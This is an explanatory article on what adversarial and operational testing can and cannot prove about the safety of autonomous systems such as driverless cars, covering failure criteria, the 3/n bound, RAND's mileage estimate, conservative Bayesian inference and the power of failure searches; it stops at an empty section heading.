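# What passing adversarial tests does and does not establish about a deployed autonomous system

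## What an adversarial test is and what passing one means

In an adversarial test, a person or an algorithm chooses conditions to try to make an autonomous system fail. Developers of driverless cars, aircraft systems, robots and software agents run these tests before release, mostly in simulation, because a well-built system rarely fails in ordinary operation and they want to find its failures before the system is in use. A failure gives the developer something to repair, but a pass is harder to interpret. Someone still has to interpret it, because testing eventually stops and the system goes into service.

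The difficulty is greatest for systems with a learned policy, which is a controller, usually a neural network, that has been trained rather than programmed to map observations (camera images, the positions of other cars) to actions (steering, braking). In hand-written software, an engineer can find the line that makes the car brake when the gap ahead falls below a certain distance and check whether that distance is right. A neural network has no such line because its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes such models as incomprehensible for the purposes of design review. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for the electronics and software of road vehicles, calls for source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a literature review combined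 with workshops among Swedish automotive experts, found that neither technique applies to deep networks.

Mathematicians can prove properties of small networks by analysing their weights. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) says that networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for this. Testers therefore treat the policy as a black box, putting it into situations and watching what it does.

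Which situations matter depends on the system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the developer intends it, such as dry city streets in daylight. The operational distribution is the range of situations the system meets in service, together with how often each occurs, which may be every minute or once in a decade. The failure probability is the chance that one run, trip or mile drawn from that distribution ends in failure. Adversarial testers search for situations likely to make the system fail instead of sampling from the operational distribution, so their results are hard to convert into a failure probability.

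### One test, step by step

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a network improves by trial and reward. Each test started from a scenario, a description of where the vehicles start, what the other road users do and what the surroundings look like. In one scenario, the car under test drives straight through an intersection while an oncoming car turns left. The benchmark has 200 scenarios of common traffic and 27 near-accidents reconstructed from collision reports published by the California Department of Motor Vehicles.

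The description gives some quantities, such as a vehicle's target speed, only as ranges. Engineers call a scenario with ranges a logical scenario, and one with every value filled in a concrete scenario. A simulator can run only concrete scenarios. The simulator here was MetaDrive, a relatively light program that computes how the vehicles move, passes the policy its observations, applies the policy's steering and braking, and repeats these steps until the run ends.

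The testers then judge the recorded run against a failure criterion. Chang and colleagues wrote 19 rules, from avoiding pedestrians to keeping the ride smooth, and a formula for each that measures how badly the car broke it. Each broken rule adds 2 to the power *m* to the run's error value, where *m* is the number of lower-priority rules beneath it, so a collision counts far more than a jerky stop. A multi-armed bandit algorithm, which divides its trials between new options and those that have worked well before, used the errors from earlier runs to pick the parameter values for each new run.

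Each scenario had a budget of 30 runs at about 20 seconds each, or ten minutes of computing. The policy broke at least one rule in 92.7% to 97.7% of the runs, depending on the group of scenarios. Many of these breaches may not have been crashes, since the rules also cover lane centring and passenger comfort. Passing a scenario would have meant that the policy broke none of the 19 rules under 30 combinations of parameter values in one simulator.

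### Three tasks and three kinds of pass

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks. Let *x* stand for everything the tester can vary during a run (the movements of other cars, gusts of wind, sensor errors), *f(x)* for the resulting run, and *p(x)* for the likelihood of *x* in the real environment.

Falsification is the search for any *x* such that *f(x)* breaks the safety requirement, and a system passes when the search ends without finding one. The likelihood *p(x)* plays no part, so a crash expected once in a million years counts as much as one expected daily. For a car in a city, this standard is nearly impossible to meet without restricting the search. Corso told Stanford HAI, in *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), that in urban driving "you can always find some pathological situation" that leads to a crash. If he is right, an urban driverless car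 that passes does so mostly because the testers limited the ranges of *x* and the search time.

Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing *x* with the highest *p(x)*. It normally returns a failure and its likelihood, and the developer accepts the system if even this failure is unlikely enough. Passing establishes how plausible the most likely known failure is, but it does not limit the total probability of failure. A thousand different failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance per trip, add up to a one-in-a-thousand chance if no two can happen on the same trip, even though each looks negligible on its own.

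Failure-probability estimation measures how often the system would fail if values of *x* occurred as often as they do in the world. This is the expected value, under *p(x)*, of a variable that is 1 when *f(x)* breaks the requirement and 0 otherwise. The system passes if the estimate is below an agreed threshold, with a stated confidence. Of the three tasks, only this one directly estimates how often the system fails under the operational distribution, and every error in *p(x)* carries over into the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) note in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that engineers typically build *p(x)* from real-world data or expert knowledge. For a failure probability of about one in a billion, plain random sampling may need billions of simulations, so researchers use importance sampling,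 in which they draw dangerous situations more often than they occur and weight the results to correct for this.

A report that a system "passed" is ambiguous unless it specifies which of these results was obtained. When Corso spoke to Stanford HAI, only two of the nine available validation tools in his survey did more than falsification, so a pass from an off-the-shelf tool at that time usually did not include an estimate of the probability of failure.

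### Why finding nothing sets no limit

One failing run shows that a failure exists, at least in the simulated system, and an engineer can usually replay it. Runs without failures establish much less. Suppose two driving policies behave identically, without failing, in every situation the testers tried, but one is safe everywhere else and the other steers into cyclists at dusk, a situation no test included. Their test records are the same, so the record cannot by itself put an upper limit on the failure rate. Any such limit requires an added assumption about the situations that nobody tried.

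In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out that finding *n* failing inputs shows that at least *n* exist, whereas security requires grounds for believing that at most *n* exist. They quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Their examples were attacks on image classifiers. A classifier that withstands one quick method of generating misleading images may still be fooled by a method that uses more computation, so a good score may reflect a weak attack rather than a strong classifier.

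Goodfellow and Papernot were considering an opponent who would search for untested inputs that cause failures, and they accepted that testing on naturally occurring inputs suffices for traditional uses of machine learning. Ordinary traffic contains few people who are trying to make a driverless car crash, so for a car it may be enough to show that untested failures are rare, rather than that there are none. Statistics can sometimes support this weaker claim. If testers draw runs at random from the operational distribution and none fails, the number of runs limits the failure probability. An adversarial search does not sample runs this way, so the same calculation does not apply to it.

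Corso is more hopeful about searches that find no failures. He told Stanford HAI that confidence in the system grows the longer the algorithms run without finding a weakness. This is compatible with the asymmetry if an empty search counts as evidence of safety only to the degree that it would probably have found a failure had there been one. If a search was bound to miss the failure, even a year of running it provides no evidence of safety.

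### The assumptions between a pass and safety in service

When a test finds no failure, concluding that the system is safe in service requires assuming that the search was strong enough, the scenarios covered what matters, the simulator was faithful, the failure criterion was right, and neither the system nor the world has changed since the test. A system can pass even when any of these assumptions is false.

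A search can stop just short of a failure. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) took simulated drives that had ended without failure, found the moments when the car had nearly failed, and slightly altered the situation at those points. Many of the near-failures became failures. Searches can also miss failures because, as Delecki and colleagues observe, falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

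The scenarios may leave out a situation that occurs in service, and a scenario that is included may still not take place during the test. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a left-turn test in which an oncoming car follows a fixed script. If the car under test approaches more cautiously than expected, the oncoming car has gone by before it arrives. The run looks like a pass because nothing collides, but the policy never had to make the decision being tested. In experiments with two rule-based cars, a conventional script runner produced the intended cut-in (another vehicle moving into the lane just ahead) in one run out of three on average. The researchers' own controller, which adjusts the other vehicles during the run, produced it in all three. Even without that controller, a tester can check whether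 the intended conflict took place before counting the run.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compares searches for failures in two simulators. The system tested was Autoware Mini, a driving system with separate modules for detection, planning and control. The cut-in scenario had four adjustable parameters: the car's target speed, the distance at which the other vehicle begins to move over, the duration of the move and the difference in speed between the vehicles. A run failed if the time to collision, meaning the seconds left before impact if both vehicles carried on as they were, fell below 0.5 seconds. Each search lasted two and a half hours and used a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the most dangerous scenarios found so far. Six searches in a simple simulator ran 600 to 630 tests each but found no failures that were confirmed in CARLA, a more detailed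 simulator. Each of six searches in CARLA ran only 270 to 375 tests but found between 59 and 182 failures.

The simple simulator gives the driving system the true positions of obstacles and uses simplified equations to move the car, so it cannot produce a failure that starts with a misperceived obstacle. Sorokin and colleagues ran scenarios for this driving system in both the simple simulator and CARLA, and the verdicts agreed 78.5% of the time, mostly on runs in which neither simulator recorded a failure. CARLA is also a simulator, and how closely it matches a physical road is a separate question.

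Corso and colleagues' mathematical formulation treats the system and its environment as fixed, so only the disturbances *x* can change the outcome. A software update or a new kind of vehicle on the road changes *f*, and the old result then no longer describes the current system or environment.

### Choosing the failure criterion

What counts as a pass depends on what the tester defines as a failure. The simplest failure criterion for a car is a collision. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses this criterion, marking a run "fail" if the car collides and "pass" otherwise.

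In one run of Chang and colleagues' scenario with an oncoming car that turns left, the car under test fails to yield and hits the other vehicle. In another run, it swerves and misses the vehicle, but leaves the drivable area and ends up on the wrong side of the road. A collision-only criterion counts only the first run as a failure, although the second was also dangerous. With a pedestrian at the roadside, the same swerve could have killed someone.

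A system that does nothing can also satisfy a ban on collisions. *Drivora* (2026) documents a driving system built on a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text together) that stood still for a long time because it mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. Corso and colleagues explain why criteria often miss this kind of fault. A safety property requires that some bad event never happens, and a single run can show that it did. A liveness property requires that some good event eventually happens, and no finite run can show that it never will. In practice, adding a deadline solves this problem. In one of their examples, the vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds, and a recorded run can show that it failed to.

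Small differences in wording also matter. In another experiment, Sorokin and colleagues fail a run if the car comes within half a metre of another vehicle or ends more than two metres from its goal. A car that clears another by 40 centimetres therefore fails under their criterion but passes under that of Ghazal and colleagues. Chang and colleagues measured the effect of rewording on recorded trajectories that people had compared in pairs. When they required only the car's centre, instead of its whole body, to stay on the correct side of the road, the trajectory ranked higher by their rules changed in 69 of the pairs.

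A criterion can also be too broad. Some collisions are unavoidable, and a policy that fails only in those has no obvious fault to repair. Ghazal and colleagues call a collision avoidable if, at some instant in the last two seconds before impact, the car had at least 5 metres of room to the side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. They calculate the stopping distance as *v*²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres for a speed of *v* metres per second, which gives about 32 metres at 20 metres per second. By this measure, 40% of the collisions that their method provoked in CARLA's built-in driver were avoidable in one set-up and 80% in the other, an average of roughly 60%. They chose the thresholds themselves and describe the measure as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

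## What failure-free runs drawn from normal operation can prove

Statistics works best when testers draw runs at random from the operational distribution. Suppose a system fails on any given run with probability *p*, and the outcome of one run has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through one run is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. The tester decides how much luck is too much to believe, conventionally 5%, and finds the value of *p* at which a clean record would be exactly that lucky:

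(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and the bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 100 clean runs the exact bound is 2.95% and the approximation gives 3%. With more runs the difference becomes negligible. A tester who wants 99% confidence instead of 95% replaces the 3 with 4.6.

The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure probability above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing the clean record, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. It does not mean that the system has a 5% chance of being worse than the bound, which also depends on how many bad systems come up for testing. If twenty developers each submit a system that fails at a rate of exactly 3/*n*, one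 of them will pass on average. If a developer restarts the count after every failure without repairing anything, five attempts raise the probability of passing from 5% to about 23%.

If a fleet of driverless taxis has completed a million trips without a failure, the 95% confidence upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 per million trips. If the fleet then makes 500,000 trips a week, a system exactly at the bound would fail 1.5 times a week on average, or 78 times a year. The system may never fail, but the million clean trips do not rule out a failure rate this high. To bring the bound down to one failure a year, the operator would need 78 million clean trips, which would take the whole fleet three years. In general, to show with 95% confidence that failures come no more than once per given period of operation on average, the system has to run for about three such periods without one.

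These figures apply only if the runs are representative of normal operation and all come from the same unchanged system. Runs from an adversarial search do not meet the first condition.

### From thousands of runs to billions of hours

The rule is practical for modest targets. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example from Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Britain. Its software-based protection system had a target of at most one failure in 1,000 demands (occasions on which the system has to act), and a hard-wired secondary system had a target of one in 10,000. For 99% confidence, the rule requires 4,600 failure-free tests of the software and 46,000 of the secondary system. Engineers can run that many tests on simulated demands.

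Some safety-critical systems have had to meet a far stricter target, a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. This requirement prompted Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By the 3/*n* rule, meeting the target takes three billion hours of failure-free operation, which is about 342,000 years for one machine, or more than three centuries for a thousand copies running day and night. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that the requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the state of the art, and that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that they have met them.

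Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA's Langley Research Center, used the same kind of arithmetic to reach the conclusion in their title, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also concluded that reliability growth models, which extrapolate the trend in failures as engineers find and fix faults, do not remove the need for excessive testing. In their view, statistical methods cannot quantify the reliability of fault-tolerant software at the level life-critical systems need either. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing for systems at its strictest safety level. But another part of the standard warns that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

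For driverless cars the usual yardstick is the human driver. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the best-known calculation of the mileage required. Zhao and colleagues reproduce it. In 2013, American traffic produced 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so if each mile counts as one run, the failure probability to beat is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The number of death-free miles needed for 95% confidence is then

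*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

A thousand cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would need almost four years to cover 275 million miles. Driving that far without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. By 2020 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles, about 7% of that distance, though fleets have driven many more since.

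Each failure increases the mileage required. One failure raises the factor of 3 to about 4.7, and two raise it to about 6.3. Showing a narrower margin over human drivers also takes many more miles. In a 2020 extension of the earlier paper, Zhao, Salako and colleagues quote RAND's figure of 4.97 billion miles to show that autonomous cars are 20% safer than human drivers when some deaths do occur. Cars with that death rate would kill about 43 people over that distance. Testers can learn sooner about less severe events. For a target of one crash in ten million miles, 30 million crash-free miles are enough, but this result limits the death rate only if the tester also knows what share of crashes are fatal.

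### Adding what the developer already knew

RAND's calculation leaves out anything the developer knew before road testing began. A car with an exhaustively checked emergency-stop system would need the same 275 million miles as a car without one. Bayesian inference can take such knowledge into account. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results to get a posterior distribution. The assessor can then make a direct claim, such as "the failure rate is below this bound with 95% probability".

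Supplying the whole prior is difficult. Assessors often choose a mathematically convenient curve, and Zhao and colleagues object that this adds assumptions nobody has justified. Those assumptions would hardly matter if the data contained many failures, but with none, the conclusion depends heavily on them. A uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities between 0 and 1 as equally likely, also makes a strong assumption. For driving, it implies an even chance that the car kills someone on more than half of all miles. This prior gives the same answer as RAND's method to within one mile.

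Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires the assessor to specify much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to cars, the assessor states one degree of confidence, θ, that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal, ε. Their example is a company that aims for cars a hundred times safer than human drivers, so ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the company has achieved this, so θ is 0.9. The assessor does not have to say how the remaining 10% is spread across higher failure probabilities.

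Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement. CBI finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim, here that the car is no deadlier than a human driver (*b* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). Imagine a sceptic who may place the 90% and the 10% anywhere that the statement allows. A clean record favours low failure rates, so the sceptic puts the whole 90% at ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. The 10% goes just above *b*, the lowest rate at which the claim is false, because a car like that is the bad car most likely to produce a clean record. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior confidence after *n* clean miles:

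θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for *n* gives 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. As a check, a car at the goal has a 99.2% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car just worse than a human driver has a 47% chance. Multiplying these chances by their prior weights gives 0.893 and 0.047, and 0.893 is 95% of their sum.

With only 10% prior confidence that the goal is met, the requirement is 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure. In the table below, the mileages for 10% and 90% come from Zhao and colleagues, and the other values follow from the same formula.

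| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe | Chance that a car just worse than a human driver would drive that far without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 0.6% |
| 50% | 273 million | 5% |
| 90% | 69 million | 47% |
| 95% | none | 100% |

The last column shows that at 90% prior confidence, nearly half of all cars slightly worse than a human driver would pass the shorter road test. The test only halves the assessor's doubt, from 10% to 5%. Most of the final 95% confidence therefore comes from the prior, and an assessor who started at 95% would need no road test.

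Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe where such confidence could come from. Many driverless cars pair the learned policy with simpler safety subsystems that can, for example, bring the vehicle to a safe stop. If these subsystems do not use machine learning, engineers can verify them by established methods. The assessor would start by setting θ to the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults over long service. The assessor would lower this value if the historical data were doubtful and could raise it after failure-free simulation.

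This argument holds only if the safety subsystem can prevent the accidents in question. A flawless emergency stop does not help if the car never detects the cyclist, or if stopping is itself dangerous. Retraining the learned policy also changes the situations in which the subsystem has to act. Zhao and colleagues say that more work is still needed on how to support prior beliefs strong enough for the reliability people now want from driverless cars.

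No number of failure-free miles can support a claim that the failure rate is below the goal, ε. The assessor has not said how the 90% is distributed among rates at or below ε, so a sceptic can place all of it at ε. To claim a lower rate, a company needs more prior evidence.

If one death occurs, the total mileage required by Zhao and colleagues' theorem rises from 69 million to about 1.6 billion, with the same 90% prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since tyres burst and engines fail even when the software is perfect. After a death, the sceptic does best to put the 90% at that minimum. A car that safe would almost never have killed anyone, so the death becomes strong evidence that the car is unsafe. The size of the increase depends on the 10⁻¹⁵ minimum, so an assessor who uses this result has to defend that number too.

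For less demanding uses, the required mileages become practical. If a farm or factory vehicle has an engineering goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim to be supported is one in 1,000, then 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets its goal reduces the requirement to fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, compared with 3,000 under the 3/*n* rule.

### Runs that share their conditions

All of these calculations treat the runs as independent. This is often reasonable for a reactor protection system, because demands are rare and the plant and the software return to the same state between them. Consecutive miles of driving, however, share a road, the weather and the time of day, so successes cluster, and a sudden change in conditions can cause a string of mistakes. If runs come in groups of 100 under shared conditions and every run in a group has the same outcome, a million clean runs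 contain only 10,000 independent trials, and the bound is 3 in 10,000 instead of 3 in a million.

Salako and Zhao put this into a model with two unknowns. One is the failure probability, *x*, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure on one run is followed by a failure on the next. The chance of *n* clean runs is

(1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals *x*, an earlier failure doesn't affect later runs, and the expression becomes (1 − *x*)ⁿ, as before. If λ is 1, it becomes 1 − *x*, because every later run has the same outcome as the first. In that case, a system that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 runs has a probability just under 0.9999 of passing every test, regardless of the number of tests.

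An assessor may be unable to rule out correlation that extreme, even though nobody expects it. Salako and Zhao considered three hypothetical assessors who, before testing, were between 60% and 83% confident that the failure probability was below one in 10,000. Each also gave a 5% probability to positive correlation between runs and 5% to negative correlation, in which failures and successes tend to alternate. Salako and Zhao then used CBI to find the lowest confidence in the bound consistent with these beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulated, that confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero.

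Positive correlation causes the fall. If runs are independent, any failure rate above zero makes a clean record less likely as it grows longer. If runs are perfectly correlated, the likelihood of a clean record does not depend on its length, so this explanation eventually becomes more probable than the others. Doubt about negative correlation has no noticeable effect, since a system that alternated between success and failure would already have failed.

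Some ordinary situations behave like perfect correlation. The tests may all be easy, or the program that judges whether a run has failed may be broken. A broken judging program will pass every run, so a million more passes would not show that it works. An assessor who suspects this has to check the program separately, for instance by giving it runs that are known failures. To address the suspicion that the runs all took place in easy conditions, the assessor can spread them over different days, routes and weather.

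A very small doubt about whether test runs are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion they support. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers a system that passes 100,000 tests, where the engineering goal is a failure probability of one in 100,000. If the runs are assumed to be independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. With a 0.35% prior probability that the runs are positively correlated, the bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times weaker. This is the worst case, in which the entire doubt is assigned to perfect correlation. Evidence that any correlation is mild would narrow the gap, and Salako and Zhao also found cases in which assuming independence made little difference.

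If the system may be entirely free of faults, confidence in the bound levels off rather than collapsing, because a faultless system would also pass every test. The limit is θ/(θ + (1 − *b*)φ), where θ is the prior confidence that there are no faults and φ is the prior doubt about positive correlation. With θ at 70% and φ at 5%, the limit is about 93%, so even endless testing would not raise confidence to 95%. This is little help for driverless cars, because Salako and Zhao do not think anyone can expect software that relies on machine learning for such a complex task to be fault-free.

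A few failures can help. Under perfect correlation, a system that failed once would fail on every run, so a failure followed by successes rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then eventually approach certainty, although the failure also means that the system needs many more clean runs. But if the assessor's doubt about correlation is at least as large as their confidence that the system meets its goal, isolated failures leave the guaranteed confidence at zero, and more testing cannot raise it. Salako and Zhao therefore advise assessors to gather enough other evidence before starting an operational test.

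### Records that omit the type of failure

An assessor also depends on what the operator recorded. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the driving system's plans and can intervene. The monitor fails if it intervenes on a safe plan (a false positive) or allows a dangerous one (a false negative). In their illustration, a full log of 50,000 decisions contains two failures of each kind. A coarser log would record four failures without their types.

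A log may be coarse for good reasons. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, nobody has seen what would have happened without braking. Someone has to reconstruct it from the recorded data using a model, and the result may be inconclusive.

Salako and Muhammad calculated how many clean decisions a monitor needs for 95% confidence, with and without information on the type of failure, and the results were identical. The results differ once a failure occurs. If the monitor reaches 95% confidence and then fails once, after about 900 billion clean decisions, an assessor who knows the type of failure may need about 10 trillion more to restore that confidence. An assessor who knows only that something failed would calculate a requirement about a thousand times smaller.

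In a different version of the problem, the gap is infinite. If the prior evidence does not rule out that every monitor good enough to meet the goal makes only false negatives, a sceptic may believe that. A single false positive would then convince the sceptic that this monitor does not meet the goal, and no number of later successes could change that conclusion. With a coarse record, the sceptic cannot use this argument, because the failure might have been a false negative. The assessor with less information therefore ends up more confident, even though the method was designed to be cautious.

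CBI guarantees the least favourable conclusion only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor supplies. If the assessor leaves out a distinction that matters, the guarantee applies to a different problem. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to calculate the confidence for every possible division of the failures into types and report the lowest, which may be zero. Four untyped failures can be divided in five ways, from four false positives and no false negatives to no false positives and four false negatives. An assessor can avoid a result of zero by showing from experience with similar monitors that neither type of error ever disappears completely. This makes the requirement finite again, though still very large.

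Zhao and colleagues describe a related mistake, which is to work out the worst-case prior for one measure and reuse it for another. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound is different from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, so using either in place of the other gives an answer that is too optimistic.

### The objection that priors are subjective

One objection to CBI is that the required mileage depends on the assessor's confidence in the system, whereas RAND's method gives everyone the same answer. For the same driverless car, the mileage fell from 476 million to 69 million when that confidence rose from 10% to 90%. Developers are likely to be the best informed about their own system, but they also have the most to gain from a high confidence figure.

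RAND's method also rests on judgements, though they are less visible. Someone has to accept that the miles are independent, that they represent future service and that the death rate stays constant. The method also does not give the probability that the car is safe, which is what a regulator wants to know. That probability depends on the assessor's prior confidence, which RAND's calculation leaves out. By the formula above, an assessor with 10% prior confidence in the goal could guarantee only 68% confidence that the car matches a human driver after RAND's 275 million miles, while one with 90% could guarantee over 99%.

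To make the judgement more rigorous, Salako and Muhammad point to formal methods for eliciting expert opinion, in which experts review the evidence and express their judgements as probabilities by a recorded procedure. American nuclear regulators used such methods in NUREG-1150, a major risk study, for quantities on which they had too little data. Because there is no objectively correct prior, the methods aim to make the judgement open to inspection and less prone to bias. The assessor can also repeat the calculation for each defensible value of θ and show how much the result changes.

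These replies make the judgement explicit and limit how much of it the assessor has to supply, but they don't ensure that it is right. Salako and Zhao themselves call the elicitation of priors an open problem. In the 69-million-mile case, the argument depends mainly on 90% confidence that the car was already a hundred times safer than a human driver. A regulator who checked only the mileage would miss that assumption, and the evidence for it has to come from somewhere other than the road test.

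## What a search for failures can prove when it finds none

Most developers cannot drive hundreds of millions of miles before release, so they look for failures in simulation and use an algorithm to steer the simulator towards dangerous situations. If the algorithm finds no failures, the resulting list of clean runs resembles a clean record from normal operation but does not support the same conclusions.

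### How search algorithms choose tests

Many searches treat testing as optimisation. The tester defines a measure of how close a run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian, and the algorithm adjusts the scenario to try to minimise it. The genetic algorithm that Sorokin and colleagues used works this way. An optimiser can get stuck at a scenario where every small change widens the gap, even though a very different scenario would end in a crash.

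Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that controls the system's surroundings during the run. The adversary is rewarded for causing a failure and penalized for each improbable disturbance, so it learns to look for the most likely failure. In one test problem that Delecki and colleagues used, based on earlier work on adaptive stress testing, a car approaches a crosswalk. At each of 100 time steps, the algorithm sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed.

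When each simulation is slow, testers can fit a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation that predicts a test's result without running the simulation. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a neural network that detects runways in camera images. Each test had two parameters, the aircraft's approach angle and its distance from the runway, and the network failed if it missed the runway. The surrogate was a Gaussian process, which predicts the outcome at an untested point from the tested points around it and is less certain the farther away they are.

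In each round, the algorithm picks one point where the surrogate is uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region. It favours situations that are likely in service, but for the first two kinds of point this preference fades over time, so the search eventually reaches unlikely situations too. Moss and colleagues then estimate the failure probability from the surrogate instead of running the simulator many more times. They reported in 2023 that their method was helping with the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft's machine-learning components.

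If a search guided by a surrogate model finds no failures, the model at least shows where its predictions are uncertain. But those predictions assume that similar situations have similar outcomes, so the model can miss a region of failures narrower than the distance between neighbouring tests. The estimated failure probability then leaves those failures out.

### What the null result says

The 3/*n* rule does not apply to the runs of a search. Each test depends on the results of earlier ones, so 600 runs may be 600 variations on two or three situations. The search also does not produce situations at the rates they occur in service. Suppose all 1,000 runs of a search are on dry roads under an overcast sky, and none fails. The rule would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure probability. If low sun blinds the camera and makes the car crash, and 2% of real trips involve low sun, the true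 failure probability is at least 2%.

The rule can also overestimate the risk, and probably does for a car that survives 1,000 of the most dangerous situations it could meet. A tester cannot tell from the number of runs alone whether the rule overestimates or underestimates the risk.

A tester can still draw a statistical conclusion about the search as a whole. Searches restarted with different random numbers are independent of each other, even though the runs within each search are not. Sorokin and colleagues ran six searches in a simple simulator and found no confirmed failures. With 95% confidence, the chance that another search of the same kind would find one is therefore at most 39%, because if it were higher, the probability of six empty searches in a row would be below 5%. This limit applies to the search and its simulator, and is little evidence about the car, which failed many times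 in CARLA.

A null result therefore means that this search, with this budget and this simulator, found nothing. What it implies about the system depends on the search's power, which is the probability that it would have found a failure if there had been one. Suppose a tester initially gives a 20% chance that the system has a certain kind of fault. If the search detects such faults 90% of the time, Bayes' theorem reduces that chance after a null result to

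(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

If the search detects them only 10% of the time, the chance falls to just 18%.

### Measuring the power of a search

A tester can measure a search's power by planting faults. The tester makes copies of the driving system with known defects, such as a half-second delay in braking or a detector that ignores motorcycles, and runs the same search on each copy with the same budget. Old versions with bugs that engineers have since repaired can also be used, and those faults are real. If the search finds the fault in each of 20 copies, its power against faults of that kind is at least 86%, with 95% confidence.

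In a similar technique called mutation testing, software engineers make small changes to a program and count how many of the altered versions, or mutants, their tests detect. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, notes that some mutants are hard to detect and others impossible.

The main weakness of this approach is that planted faults may be easier to find than unknown ones. A planted braking delay affects almost every scenario, whereas the faults left in a well-tested learned policy may appear only in unusual combinations of circumstances. To allow for this, a tester can plant a fault that appears only under narrow conditions, such as a certain range of speeds and distances, and keep narrowing them until the search begins to miss it. The null result is then evidence against faults that are at least as easy to trigger as the hardest planted fault the search reliably found.

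Published comparisons of search algorithms are of limited help here. In *On the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing of Robots* (2022), Weng and colleagues write that claims of success for adversarial methods rest mostly on intuition and empirical observation. They examine whether algorithms that explore in different ways can be compared fairly, a property they call comparability, and what would prove that one algorithm is more aggressive than another. They conclude that it makes no sense to look for the most aggressive algorithm where comparability does not exist.

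One algorithm might, for example, quickly find failures involving pedestrians and another those involving lorries, so their ranking depends on the weaknesses of the robot under test. According to the paper, existing studies have mostly observed one robot in one test system. An algorithm that did well in such a study may be poor at finding failures in a different robot, so developers need to measure its performance on versions of their own.

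### Importance sampling

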